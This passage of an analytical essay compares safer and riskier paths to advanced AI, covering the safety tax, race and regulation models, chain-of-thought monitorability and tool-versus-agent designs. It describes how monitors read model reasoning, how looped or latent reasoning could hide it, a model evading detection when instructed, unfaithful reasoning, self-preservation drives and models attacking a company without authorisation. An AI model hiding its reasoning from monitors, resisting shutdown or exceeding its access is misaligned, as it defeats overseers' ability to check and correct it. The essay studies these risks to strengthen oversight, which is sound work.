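Fletcher and Khan focus on Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, that year. They conclude that the letter was a competitive move, not a genuine expression of concern. This is the weakest argument in their study. They date the founding of xAI to March 2023 in one place and July in another, which matters for a claim about the order of events. Musk's motives are also not evidence of Bengio's or Russell's, since neither ran a rival company.

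This decision point was easy to identify because the letter specified the action, the threshold and the duration. It was hard to act on because it addressed every developer at once, and each had to decide alone. If only OpenAI had paused, Google and Anthropic could have spent the six months catching up without breaking the letter's terms, since the limit was the level of GPT-4, which no rival had publicly reached. Both companies released models of roughly that standard about a year after GPT-4. OpenAI could therefore probably have paused for six months and kept its lead, but its managers could not have known that in March 2023.

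If Altman's account was accurate, a pause might also have changed little about what OpenAI trained that summer. Its main value would have been the shared rules and a precedent for stopping by agreement. Unlike a chatbot launch, these require companies to act together, so they are harder to replace by waiting for another company to act. In October 2025 the institute went further and published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

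### Chips that nobody chose for AI

Nearly all the leading models use the same architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The decisions above don't explain why, but hardware may be part of the reason. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that a research idea sometimes wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

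Her main example is the neural network itself. By the 1980s researchers had most of the ingredients, including a practical way to adjust a network according to its errors. But a neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications, and ordinary processors did most of their calculations one after another. Graphics chips, developed for video games, do many at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips.

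The transformer benefited from the same hardware. Older language models process a passage word by word, while a transformer in training can process all the words together, which uses more of a graphics chip's capacity. Chip companies then designed new chips for this kind of calculation. Hooker notes that a new chip costs tens of millions of dollars and takes years to develop, so few companies will make one for an unproven idea. Fletcher and Khan see a similar constraint in Nvidia's dominance as a supplier, because the company's view of what is worth supporting limits what any laboratory can realistically try.

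A safer architecture could therefore carry a safety tax before anyone has properly tested it, simply because it runs slowly on chips designed for other architectures. A government or foundation could reduce that tax by paying for suitable hardware. But Hooker's argument, like the gas-cooled reactor example, does not show that any neglected design would have been better.

A decision point is also hard to find in this history. Millions of people bought graphics chips to play games, and none of them were choosing a path for AI. If one manufacturer had stayed out of the market, another would have sold similar chips to the same customers.

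### Seeing the fork and seeing what depends on it

People argued openly about the for-profit arm, access to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the pause. They could recognise these decision points at the time because somebody had announced a policy or made a demand. The importance of ChatGPT became clear only after its launch. Other decision points are visible mainly in hindsight. For instance, Fletcher and Khan suggest that Google could have used 2017 to 2019 to bring the industry together around common rules for large language models. But the transformer paper was about machine translation, and its readers had little reason to expect that the method would need such rules.

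Even when people recognized that a decision was important, they did not always foresee its consequences. The debate over GPT-2 was largely about spam and fake news. Offering its successor, GPT-3, through a paid interface also helped make OpenAI reliant on sales, which gave it a reason to launch new products quickly. A developer that carefully reviewed only the decisions that seemed important would have examined the creation of the for-profit arm at length and released ChatGPT without the same scrutiny. Requiring a review before every public release would work better, because no one would have to predict which releases will matter.

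## How to tell a safer path from a riskier one

A developer that reviews every release still has to judge whether a different kind of system would have been safer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares plans for advanced AI by their chance of ending in one of three disasters: AI systems escaping human control, people misusing AI to cause catastrophic harm, or a war between great powers over AI. None of these has happened, so nobody can count how often each path leads to one. People have to compare paths by properties that they can observe beforehand and have some reason to connect with disaster.

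### Seven criteria

Proposals for safer AI development mostly appeal to the following properties.

| Criterion | What an assessor would measure |
|---|---|
| Monitorability | How much deliberately planted misbehaviour a monitor catches from the system's reasoning and actions |
| Limits on autonomy | How long the system works without a person's approval, and which tools and accounts it can use |
| Verifiable behaviour | How much of the system's work outsiders can prove correct or test, and how well tests predict what it does in use |
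| Reversibility | The time and money needed to withdraw the system or switch to another design |
| Pace relative to safety work | The delay between a new ability and a tested safeguard for it |
| Spread of power | How many independent organisations can run the system, and who can overrule its owner |
| Safety tax | The extra cost, delay and lost performance compared with the riskier path |

A system can do well on one criterion and badly on a similar one. For example, anyone can check that a chess program's moves are legal, but its programmers may be unable to explain why it chose them. The pace of development depends on the company as well as the design. The same design is riskier if the company releases new models every six months and its safety team needs a year to test each one.

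Some developers already take reversibility into account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta decide which risks to track partly by whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable." But companies' frameworks mostly concern what a given model can do. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores for dangerous capabilities. xAI can use such a threshold to decide when a model needs more safeguards, but not to find out whether another kind of model with the same abilities would need fewer.

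Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, has asked which paths to powerful AI people should boost. The comparison is only useful between systems of equal ability, since a weak system is nearly always safer than a strong one. Boosting a path can also make powerful AI arrive sooner. Suppose a foundation pays for software that makes a readable design easier to build. This probably reduces the risk if the developers who use the software would otherwise have built something unreadable, but if they would have built the readable design anyway, it only helps them finish sooner.

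### Where the criteria conflict

The clearest conflict between these criteria is over open-weight models. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas a model spreads cheaply once its developer publishes the weights (parameters). Publishing them spreads power, because universities, small companies and foreign governments can run the model without anyone's permission. It also lets outside researchers study the model's internals. But publication is hard to reverse, and the developer cannot monitor what people do with the model.

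No measurement can settle the conflict between widening access and preventing misuse, because people disagree about which disaster is more likely. Someone who mainly fears that one company will dominate everyone else has reason to accept more misuse in return for wider access, while someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics has reason to restrict access to limit misuse.

When nobody knows which fear is better founded, there is an argument for keeping a model's weights private for now, because the developer can publish them later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. However, the decision to wait may be just as hard to undo if the developer becomes too powerful to challenge in the meantime.

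Slowing AI development can also conflict with keeping power spread out. In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers how to slow an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI very quickly. One option is to give a single country or coalition a large lead, so that it can stop and start without being overtaken. MacAskill warns that such a leader could become extremely powerful and then autocratic. He therefore prefers versions that divide power, for example between several companies in the leading country. But those companies might race each other, which would use up some of the time the lead was supposed to provide.

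### The safety tax

A safer path can do well on the first six criteria and still be too expensive for anyone to take. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the safety tax, also called the alignment tax, as the extra money, developer time and computing power needed to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one, plus any performance lost. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* says the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky came up with the idea and the researcher Paul Christiano popularized it.

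The alignment tax, meaning the usefulness a system loses by being made safe, can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to build the unsafe version, to total, where the safe version is useless. *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the more hopeful possibility that the properties that make a system safe also make it more capable. For instance, a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell than one that doesn't.

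Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: worse performance, higher development costs and a longer wait before deployment. Which part matters most depends on the competition. For example, AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates training advanced AI systems to have human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not competitive on date, because the method is probably hard to get right. That delay would matter little if AI transformed the economy slowly, but a great deal if the first capable system decided the outcome.

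If a safer path is never competitive, most developers won't take it, and the world faces the risk of whatever they build instead. The path could even increase that risk if the most careful company adopts it, falls behind, and leaves less careful companies to build AGI first. Christiano distinguishes two ways to prevent this: companies and governments can become willing to accept the safer path's competitive disadvantage, or researchers can reduce it.

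*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests reducing the safety tax by using expensive, highly safe agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and does 1% of the work, total costs rise by only 9%. If it costs a hundred times as much, they rise by 99%. The scheme also needs a reliable way to recognise the dangerous tasks, because missing even one could lead to catastrophe.

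A path's safety tax today may also be a poor guide to its tax later. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) measures the tax as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability, and lets it change as the technology improves. Some safety problems have a lasting solution. Fire-resistant materials, for example, work in much taller buildings than their inventors had in mind. Other problems keep returning, as in computer security, where each new system gives attackers new openings.

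Cotton-Barratt thinks the highest safety tax a technology requires matters most, followed by how suddenly that peak arrives, how long it lasts and what tax remains afterwards. He expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, a design that needs 5% today and 200% at the peak could be harder to keep safe than one that needs 20% throughout, yet a company comparing only this year's taxes would choose the first.

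### A safer path that might lose the race

Delay is the part of the tax that most directly affects who builds AGI first. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company can take path A, which carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, or path B, which is slower but carries a 4% chance. If a rival builds AGI first, the rival's system carries a 20% chance.

Let q be the chance that the rival overtakes the company on path B. Assume for now that the rival never overtakes it on path A, and that only the first AGI can cause a catastrophe. The risk on path B is then

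4% × (1 − q) + 20% × q = 4% + 16% × q.

Path B is better when its total risk is less than 10%, which means that q, the rival's chance of overtaking, must be below 6/16, or 37.5%. B's total risk is 8% if the rival has a 25% chance of overtaking and 12% if it has a 50% chance.

The limit moves a good deal when the figures change:

| Change to the example | B is better if the chance of being overtaken is below |
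|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| The rival's system carries 40% | 16.7% |
| The rival's system carries 12% | 75% |
| Path B carries 8% | 16.7% |
| Path B carries 1% | 47.4% |
| The rival also has a 20% chance of overtaking on path A | 50% |

Making B almost perfectly safe raises the limit by only ten percentage points, while reducing the rival's risk from 20% to 12% doubles the limit. A company with a good safety technique might therefore reduce total risk more by giving it to its rival than by perfecting it alone, as long as the rival doesn't respond by taking more risks elsewhere.

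The assumption that only the first AGI matters is more important than any of the figures. Suppose instead that both companies eventually build their systems, and each can independently cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28% if the company takes path A, and 1 − 0.96 × 0.80 = 23.2% if it takes path B. B is always better in this case, regardless of who finishes first. So a company that says it must race for the sake of safety has to explain how finishing first would let it prevent a catastrophe caused by the second developer. It also has a financial reason to overestimate how fast and how careless its rival is.

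### Regulating before or after the harm

A regulator has to compare paths before anyone knows how harmful they are. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Joshua Gans, 2024) models this problem with two technologies, A and B, that are useful throughout the economy. Half the industries are better suited to A and half to B. In each of two periods, scientists choose which technology to work on, and each technology may advance by a fixed amount. An advance is more likely when more scientists work on that technology.

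Each technology has the same chance, at most one half, of being harmful, and the harm falls on people other than its users and makers. Firms and scientists ignore this harm unless the regulator acts. In the main version of the model, people can discover harm only by using a technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Gans assumes the harm exceeds the benefit of one advance but not of two, so a harmful technology is worth using only if it has advanced twice.

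This last assumption means that the regulator should sometimes want more scientists on a technology known to be harmful than on one that may be safe, which Gans calls doubling down. Suppose each advance is worth 10 and the harm is 14. After the first period, A has advanced once and firms have discovered that it is harmful, while B has not advanced. Another advance would make A worth 20 − 14 = 6. If B has a 40% chance of being harmful, one advance would make it worth 10 − 0.4 × 14 = 4.4 on average, so A should get more scientists. If B's chance of being harmful is only 20%, it would be worth 7.2 on average and should get more scientists than A.

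Gans then compares four rules that a regulator could apply once there is evidence of harm, and ranks them from worst to best:

1. A ban on further research does worst, because firms go on using the harmful technology as it is.
2. A ban on adoption stops the use, but also removes any reason to improve the technology until it is worth having.
3. A tax equal to the harm lets firms use the technology if it improves enough to cover the tax.
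4. Liability, under which those responsible pay after harm occurs, does at least as well as the tax. It also makes people cautious about a technology whose harm is still uncertain, since they might have to pay later.

The case for later penalties weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $50 trillion of damage could pay for at most a fiftieth of it, so liability would deter it far too little. Gans includes a similar cap on penalties, but in his model the harm is never more than twice the benefit of a single advance. He accepts that the case for bans is stronger if a harmful technology would not be worth using even after two advances. The argument for doubling down also fails in that case, because improving the technology would never make it worth using. For the most serious risks of AGI, the model therefore supports rules set in advance and research on alternatives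 more than its headline ranking suggests.

Gans leaves irreversible choices out of this model but studies them in a companion paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). Suppose adopting AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also causes damage of 30 in both periods. On average, society loses 2 in the first period, since 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2. If society can reverse the adoption, it will stop after seeing damage and continue otherwise, so it gains an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the second period and 4 overall. If it cannot reverse the adoption, it loses an average of 2 in each period, or 4 in total.

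The chance to learn from using AI is a reason to adopt it faster if adoption can be reversed. If it can't, someone who expects AI to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly than they would if there were nothing to learn. A pessimist may still want a small trial if the odds are only slightly unfavourable. Acemoglu and Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) because they assume that society learns about the risks over time, whether or not it adopts the technology. In their model, gradual adoption is best, and if damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when technical progress is faster.

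These economists disagree largely about whether tests can reveal the important harms before release. Gans argues that laboratory tests miss harms that appear only when many people change their behaviour, such as students losing motivation because AI does their work. That is a good reason to learn about classroom software by using it, but a poor reason to do the same with a system that might escape human control, because there might be no later chance to apply the lesson.

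### Keeping options open

Gans also recommends paying for research on several AI architectures even if one dominates the market. Otherwise, by the time the dominant one turns out to be harmful, it may be too far ahead for anyone to switch, as happened with nuclear reactors.

MacAskill makes a broader case for delaying decisions that would commit civilisation to one course. He argues that people don't yet know enough to settle questions such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own resources in space, so new laws and institutions in these areas should expire unless renewed. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, opened negotiations on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, countries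 other than the United States were more willing to join.

MacAskill would apply the same reasoning to the pace of AI. A leading country could keep people involved in AI research decisions even when machines could do the work faster. It could also leave its computing power divided between companies, since pooling it would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much. He describes all his proposals as preliminary and expects many to prove misguided.

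Keeping options open lets people put off judging which path is safest, but an option can disappear while they wait. If a government merely postpones its decision, companies may become locked in to one design before it chooses. Keeping a second design available takes money for a team, suitable chips and a working prototype. A government that cannot pay for every design still has to guess which ones are worth keeping.

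### A safer kind of system or a more careful builder

All these comparisons assume that the risk depends heavily on the kind of system, but it may depend more on how carefully the developer builds it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) organises safety research as defence in depth, with several layers of protection that back each other up. Developers assess the risks, build the system to be trustworthy, and keep control of it after deployment. Most of this work is useful for any design. In Cotton-Barratt's model, too, risk falls as developers spend more on safety.

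Nuclear power offers good evidence for this objection. The Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa plants in Japan both used boiling-water reactors, and Onagawa was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake. But its builders had put it on higher ground, and it shut down safely while three reactors at Fukushima melted down.

Some designs need much more care than others. Losing cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction in the Chernobyl reactor, whereas it slows the reaction in a light-water reactor. Chernobyl's operators made serious mistakes, but the reactor's design made those mistakes far more dangerous. Similarly, even the most diligent AI developer can't catch a bad plan by reading a model's reasoning if the model reasons in numbers that nobody can interpret.

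*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to think that effort alone may not remove the alignment tax. Young assumes that a model represents safety and each of its abilities as directions in a vector space. The tax rate τ, between 0 and 1, is the square of the overlap between the safety direction and the space spanned by the abilities. If training can move the model by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves every ability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). At τ = 0.75, this is half the largest gain possible with no overlap.

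Young splits the tax rate into two parts, roughly τ = τ₀ + m/d, where m is the number of abilities that overlap with safety only by accident and d is the number of dimensions in the model. With 1,000 such abilities, the accidental part is 0.1 in a model with 10,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 100,000. This part can therefore be much smaller in a larger model, unless m grows as fast as d. But τ₀ comes from the structure of the data and the tasks, so it remains at any size, and a developer can reduce it only by changing what the model learns. Young has not tested this prediction experimentally. His formula also describes adjustments to a single model, so it can't rank two different designs.

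Design and care can both affect risk, and a company may have to trade one for the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that path A carries a 5% risk with careful work and 20% without, while path B carries 2% with careful work and 8% without. Careful work on B is the best choice. But if B costs so much that the company would have to cut its testing, raising B's risk to 8%, it should choose careful work on A, at 5%.

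## Keeping AI reasoning readable

Today's leading AI models work through hard problems in written text, so a person or another program can follow much of their reasoning. This is partly luck. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute recalls that ten years ago researchers expected AI agents to reason entirely in numbers, which would have left people to judge them by behaviour alone. Developers could still lose this advantage by building models that reason more in numbers or by training models in ways that make the text less informative.

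### How a model reasons in text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write one token, the model goes through four steps:

1. It turns every token so far into a list of numbers.
2. It passes these lists through its layers, each of which recalculates them.
3. It uses the last layer's list for the latest token, called the hidden state, to give every token in its vocabulary a probability.
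4. It picks a token and adds it to the text.

The model then starts again with the longer text. A chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens.

Picking a token discards most of the hidden state. The early model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each choice records at most 16 bits of information, while the hidden state in its smallest version has 768 numbers. But the text also works as a memory. Later layers can use what earlier layers calculated, but a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. So a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before has to pass through the text.

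*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without choosing a token at each step. The model feeds its hidden state straight back in as its next input, and returns to text for the answer. The researchers first trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then replaced the first written step with hidden states, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained.

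### What a developer would gain

Hao and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles. The steps in the table include both written tokens and hidden states.

| Test | Written reasoning | Hidden reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 42.9% correct, 25.0 steps | 34.1%, 8.2 steps | 16.5%, 2.2 steps |
| ProntoQA | 98.8%, 92.5 steps | 99.8%, 9.0 steps | 93.8%, 3.0 steps |
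| ProsQA | 77.5%, 49.4 steps | 97.0%, 14.2 steps | 76.7%, 8.2 steps |

Hidden reasoning needed far fewer steps in every case. Its advantage over written reasoning was largest on ProsQA, where the model has to find a path through linked statements with many dead ends. Hao and colleagues think this is because a hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written word commits the model to one.

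However, their comparison weakens that explanation. When they removed the written steps on the same schedule without replacing them with hidden states, the model still scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so most of the gain on that test seems to come from the training schedule. Hidden states did help on mathematics, where the model scored only 21.6% without them, but writing the steps out worked better still. Open research on this kind of reasoning has also stayed small in scale. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines Coconut and a related method in models with at most 4 billion parameters.

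In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used a milder design in its frontier model GPT-6 Astra, building it partly as a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends its numbers through the same block of layers more than once before it picks a token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay written just before Astra's release, quotes a lower estimate. In that result, running a block twice helped as much as having 1.38 times as many parameters, so a looped model could match an ordinary one with about 28% fewer parameters.

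Critics and defenders of looping disagree about how much reasoning it hides. Kahn describes the repeated passes as reasoning that is never written out. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, replies that looping adds calculation before each token, as making the model bigger would, and doesn't suppress the chain of thought. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's calculation, meaning the number of operations that must run in sequence, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4."

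*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues, much as Raschka does, that a 32-layer model looped twice is not inherently harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model, and credits the point to a commentator called thebes. But a factor of two may matter more than it sounds. The essay's author helped measure how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, and found that 1.3 times as many layers doubled that length. If that pattern held, twice as many layers would make it about six times as long (1.3^2.64 ≈ 2, and 2^2.64 ≈ 6.2). The author isn't confident in the 1.3 figure and expects loops to add less than new layers do.

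### The case for keeping reasoning readable

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for protecting written reasoning. The paper has 41 authors, including Pachocki and other staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Its four endorsers are Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, two OpenAI co-founders who had left the company.

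Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour. On hard tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down because it has no other memory for long calculations. On easier tasks, it often does so anyway, out of a habit learned in training. The second reason is weaker because further training could change the habit. The first holds only while the architecture gives the model no other way to do long calculations, and only for harms that require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms probably do, especially those that require planning ahead, but they call the question open.

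The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If readability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. The paper doesn't ask anyone to promise never to adopt an unreadable design, and it allows that a developer might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in exchange for a much better-behaved model.

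### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

Even a model that reasons entirely in text can become hard to monitor if its rewards depend on that text. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever the program works. The reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads, so training puts no direct pressure on the text to look good. If the company also scores the reasoning, training favours text that scores well, which may reveal less about what the model is doing.

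The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give pleasing answers can change how it reasons in text. If human raters see the reasoning, their opinion of it can also influence the reward.

OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalizing its models for what their reasoning says. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes a rule of "not supervising the reasoning process" that goes back to the company's first reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI hid that model's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from training pressure in the long term. If customers could read it, their complaints would give the company a reason to train the text to look respectable.

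The rule has proved difficult to keep. OpenAI disclosed that in some training of recent models, the automated graders that help set rewards had accidentally seen the chain of thought, but it also published evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Separating the graders from the chain of thought more strictly would prevent such accidents, but it wouldn't solve a second problem that Pachocki raises. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.

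### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model do a task while a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the testers add a hint to a problem, and the monitor judges whether the hint changed the answer. The testers know whether it did, so they can score the monitor. They repeat the test with the monitor reading only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and final answer, or all of these.

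The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

In December 2025 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability. Nine months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a decline in monitorability from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed when the testers compared long chains. Astra's actions and final answers were easier to interpret than Sol's, but a monitor that read these along with the chain of thought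 still did worse overall with Astra.

OpenAI also tests whether a model can follow instructions about the style of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its chain of thought probably can't disguise it either. For chains of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had found that this control declined with longer reasoning and more training.

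When instructed to avoid detection in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required, which supports Korbak and colleagues' first reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, less informative reasoning could also produce fewer flags.

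Pachocki attributes the decline to three causes other than looping: reasoning gets mixed with supervised messages, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down. He hopes to reverse the trend, partly by training monitors that also read the network's internal numbers. Hao and colleagues' experiments give some support for this approach, since hidden states in mathematics problems often matched intermediate results in the calculation.

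### Does the text reflect what the model computes?

A chain of thought may leave out what produced an answer, or give a plausible reason that had little to do with it. In tests on one set of health questions, for example, Astra's answers shifted when testers changed the question, but the justification in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. If models regularly do this, protecting the chain of thought could preserve a misleading record.

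Korbak and colleagues accept that the chain of thought is incomplete and warn against a false sense of safety, but argue that it can still be useful. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, which suggests the text is not mostly invented. A suspicious passage is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a clean chain of thought is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. This is especially true for tasks the model could do without writing out its reasoning, which will become more common as models get deeper.

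### Noticing a switch and reversing it

A company's researchers know when they change the architecture, but outsiders may not. The public learned of Astra's reported change from the press only days before release, too late to switch architectures without training the model again. Redwood Research wants companies to publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. It proposes measuring opaque serial depth, the longest chain of calculations between one readable point and the next.

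Researchers disagree about how many operations in a row a model should be allowed to perform without passing through words. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a proposal by Fabien Roger of Anthropic to count a model as reasoning mainly in text if it never exceeds 100,000. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so this would allow about 250 passes. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks a limit has to be very low to be of much use.

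The decline that Pachocki describes would be harder to notice than a new architecture because it can happen without anyone deciding on it. Each model a company trains could be slightly more capable than the last but write down less of its reasoning. Regular testing can reveal this, and OpenAI has published much of its test suite so that other developers can report comparable figures. It has also said it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

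How easily a developer could return to readable reasoning depends on what it changed. Coconut starts from an ordinary model, so a developer that kept a copy could return to it and lose only the later training. A looped model is harder to replace, but the developer may be able to run it with fewer loops. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worries about a change in the other direction, because Astra's design might include a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up under competitive pressure.

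It isn't clear that using more loops would be worthwhile. According to a literature summary in the essay, one model with 3.5 billion parameters used an average of 32 loops in training, while the largest published looped model, with 20 billion, uses two. The essay's author had an AI model write the summary and had not read most of the papers, so this is only weak evidence that developers have limited incentive to add loops.

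### Holding out alone

A single developer could probably keep its models' reasoning readable if the safety tax were small. Readable reasoning has some commercial value because it helps a company find out why its product went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened. A developer whose models' reasoning was unreadable would lack that evidence after an accident.

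But avoiding looping could be expensive. If looping saved 28% of the cost of running a model, a developer that refused to use it would pay about 1.4 times as much as its rivals for the same performance. If it saved 90%, the developer would pay ten times as much. Some buyers might accept the first difference for a system they could audit, but few would accept the second. Avoiding looping also wouldn't be enough if reasoning continued to become gradually less readable. OpenAI found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power for each answer. A developer that chose this route would therefore pay more every time a customer used its models.

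TNW (2026), a technology news site, reports that people on both sides of the argument over Astra had signed the 2025 paper. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. The 2025 paper asked developers to consider monitorability but set no minimum, so a company can follow its advice and still release a model after recording a decline in monitorability.

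## Building agents or building systems that only predict and advise

Unreadable reasoning is more dangerous in a system that can act on it. A chatbot's bad plan has no effect until a person follows it, but an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps by itself, may carry out the plan before anyone reads it. Developers could avoid much of this danger by building systems that only answer questions and leave people to decide what to do. Researchers have proposed versions of this idea since at least 2012.

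### Alternatives to a general agent

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction between tools and agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worried about superintelligent agents. He imagined two programs that each calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The agent carries out the action, while the tool only shows the user the action, its likely results and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds the fastest route but doesn't drive the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that a driver can check a route at a glance, but nobody could check a superhuman plan for something like reorganising an economy, so the user would have to trust the tool's summary of what the plan would do.

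In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that companies could instead get superhuman ability from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. For example, one service might design a circuit, another test it and a third estimate its cost, while people decide what to build. Even AI research could work this way, so no single system would need goals that outlast its current task. The weak point is that someone has to coordinate the services, and a program that does this well for many kinds of work is hard to tell apart from a general agent.

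In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which would let AI systems act, but only with a proof. The scheme needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks whether the system's behaviour meets the specification in that model. In a power grid, the model would contain the physics of the lines and the specification would forbid overloading them. The proof covers only what the model includes, so if the model leaves out the chance that an operator is tricked into ignoring an alarm, the proof doesn't cover it. The approach therefore suits engineering much better than persuasion, politics or anything else that depends on how people behave.

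In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed that governments stop developers from building systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He thinks the danger comes from combining all three properties. He would still allow software that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is intelligent but narrow, and self-driving cars, which are autonomous but only drive. He also wants strict liability for anyone who comes close to the full combination, and a cap on training runs of 10²⁷ calculations, about fifty times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than autonomy, but a cap on training would not stop a company from making an existing model far more autonomous by connecting it to a web browser and a bank account.

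These proposals mostly limit what a system may do. They don't explain how to train a powerful model that has no aims of its own, and a model with its own aims could mislead people through its answers alone.

### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter, has made the most detailed attempt to fill this gap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces unwanted goals to two parts of ordinary training. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for getting results, which can reinforce self-preservation because staying switched on helps with almost any result. The paper proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would learn to explain what it observes instead of imitating or pleasing people.

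The 2025 design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data. The other, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

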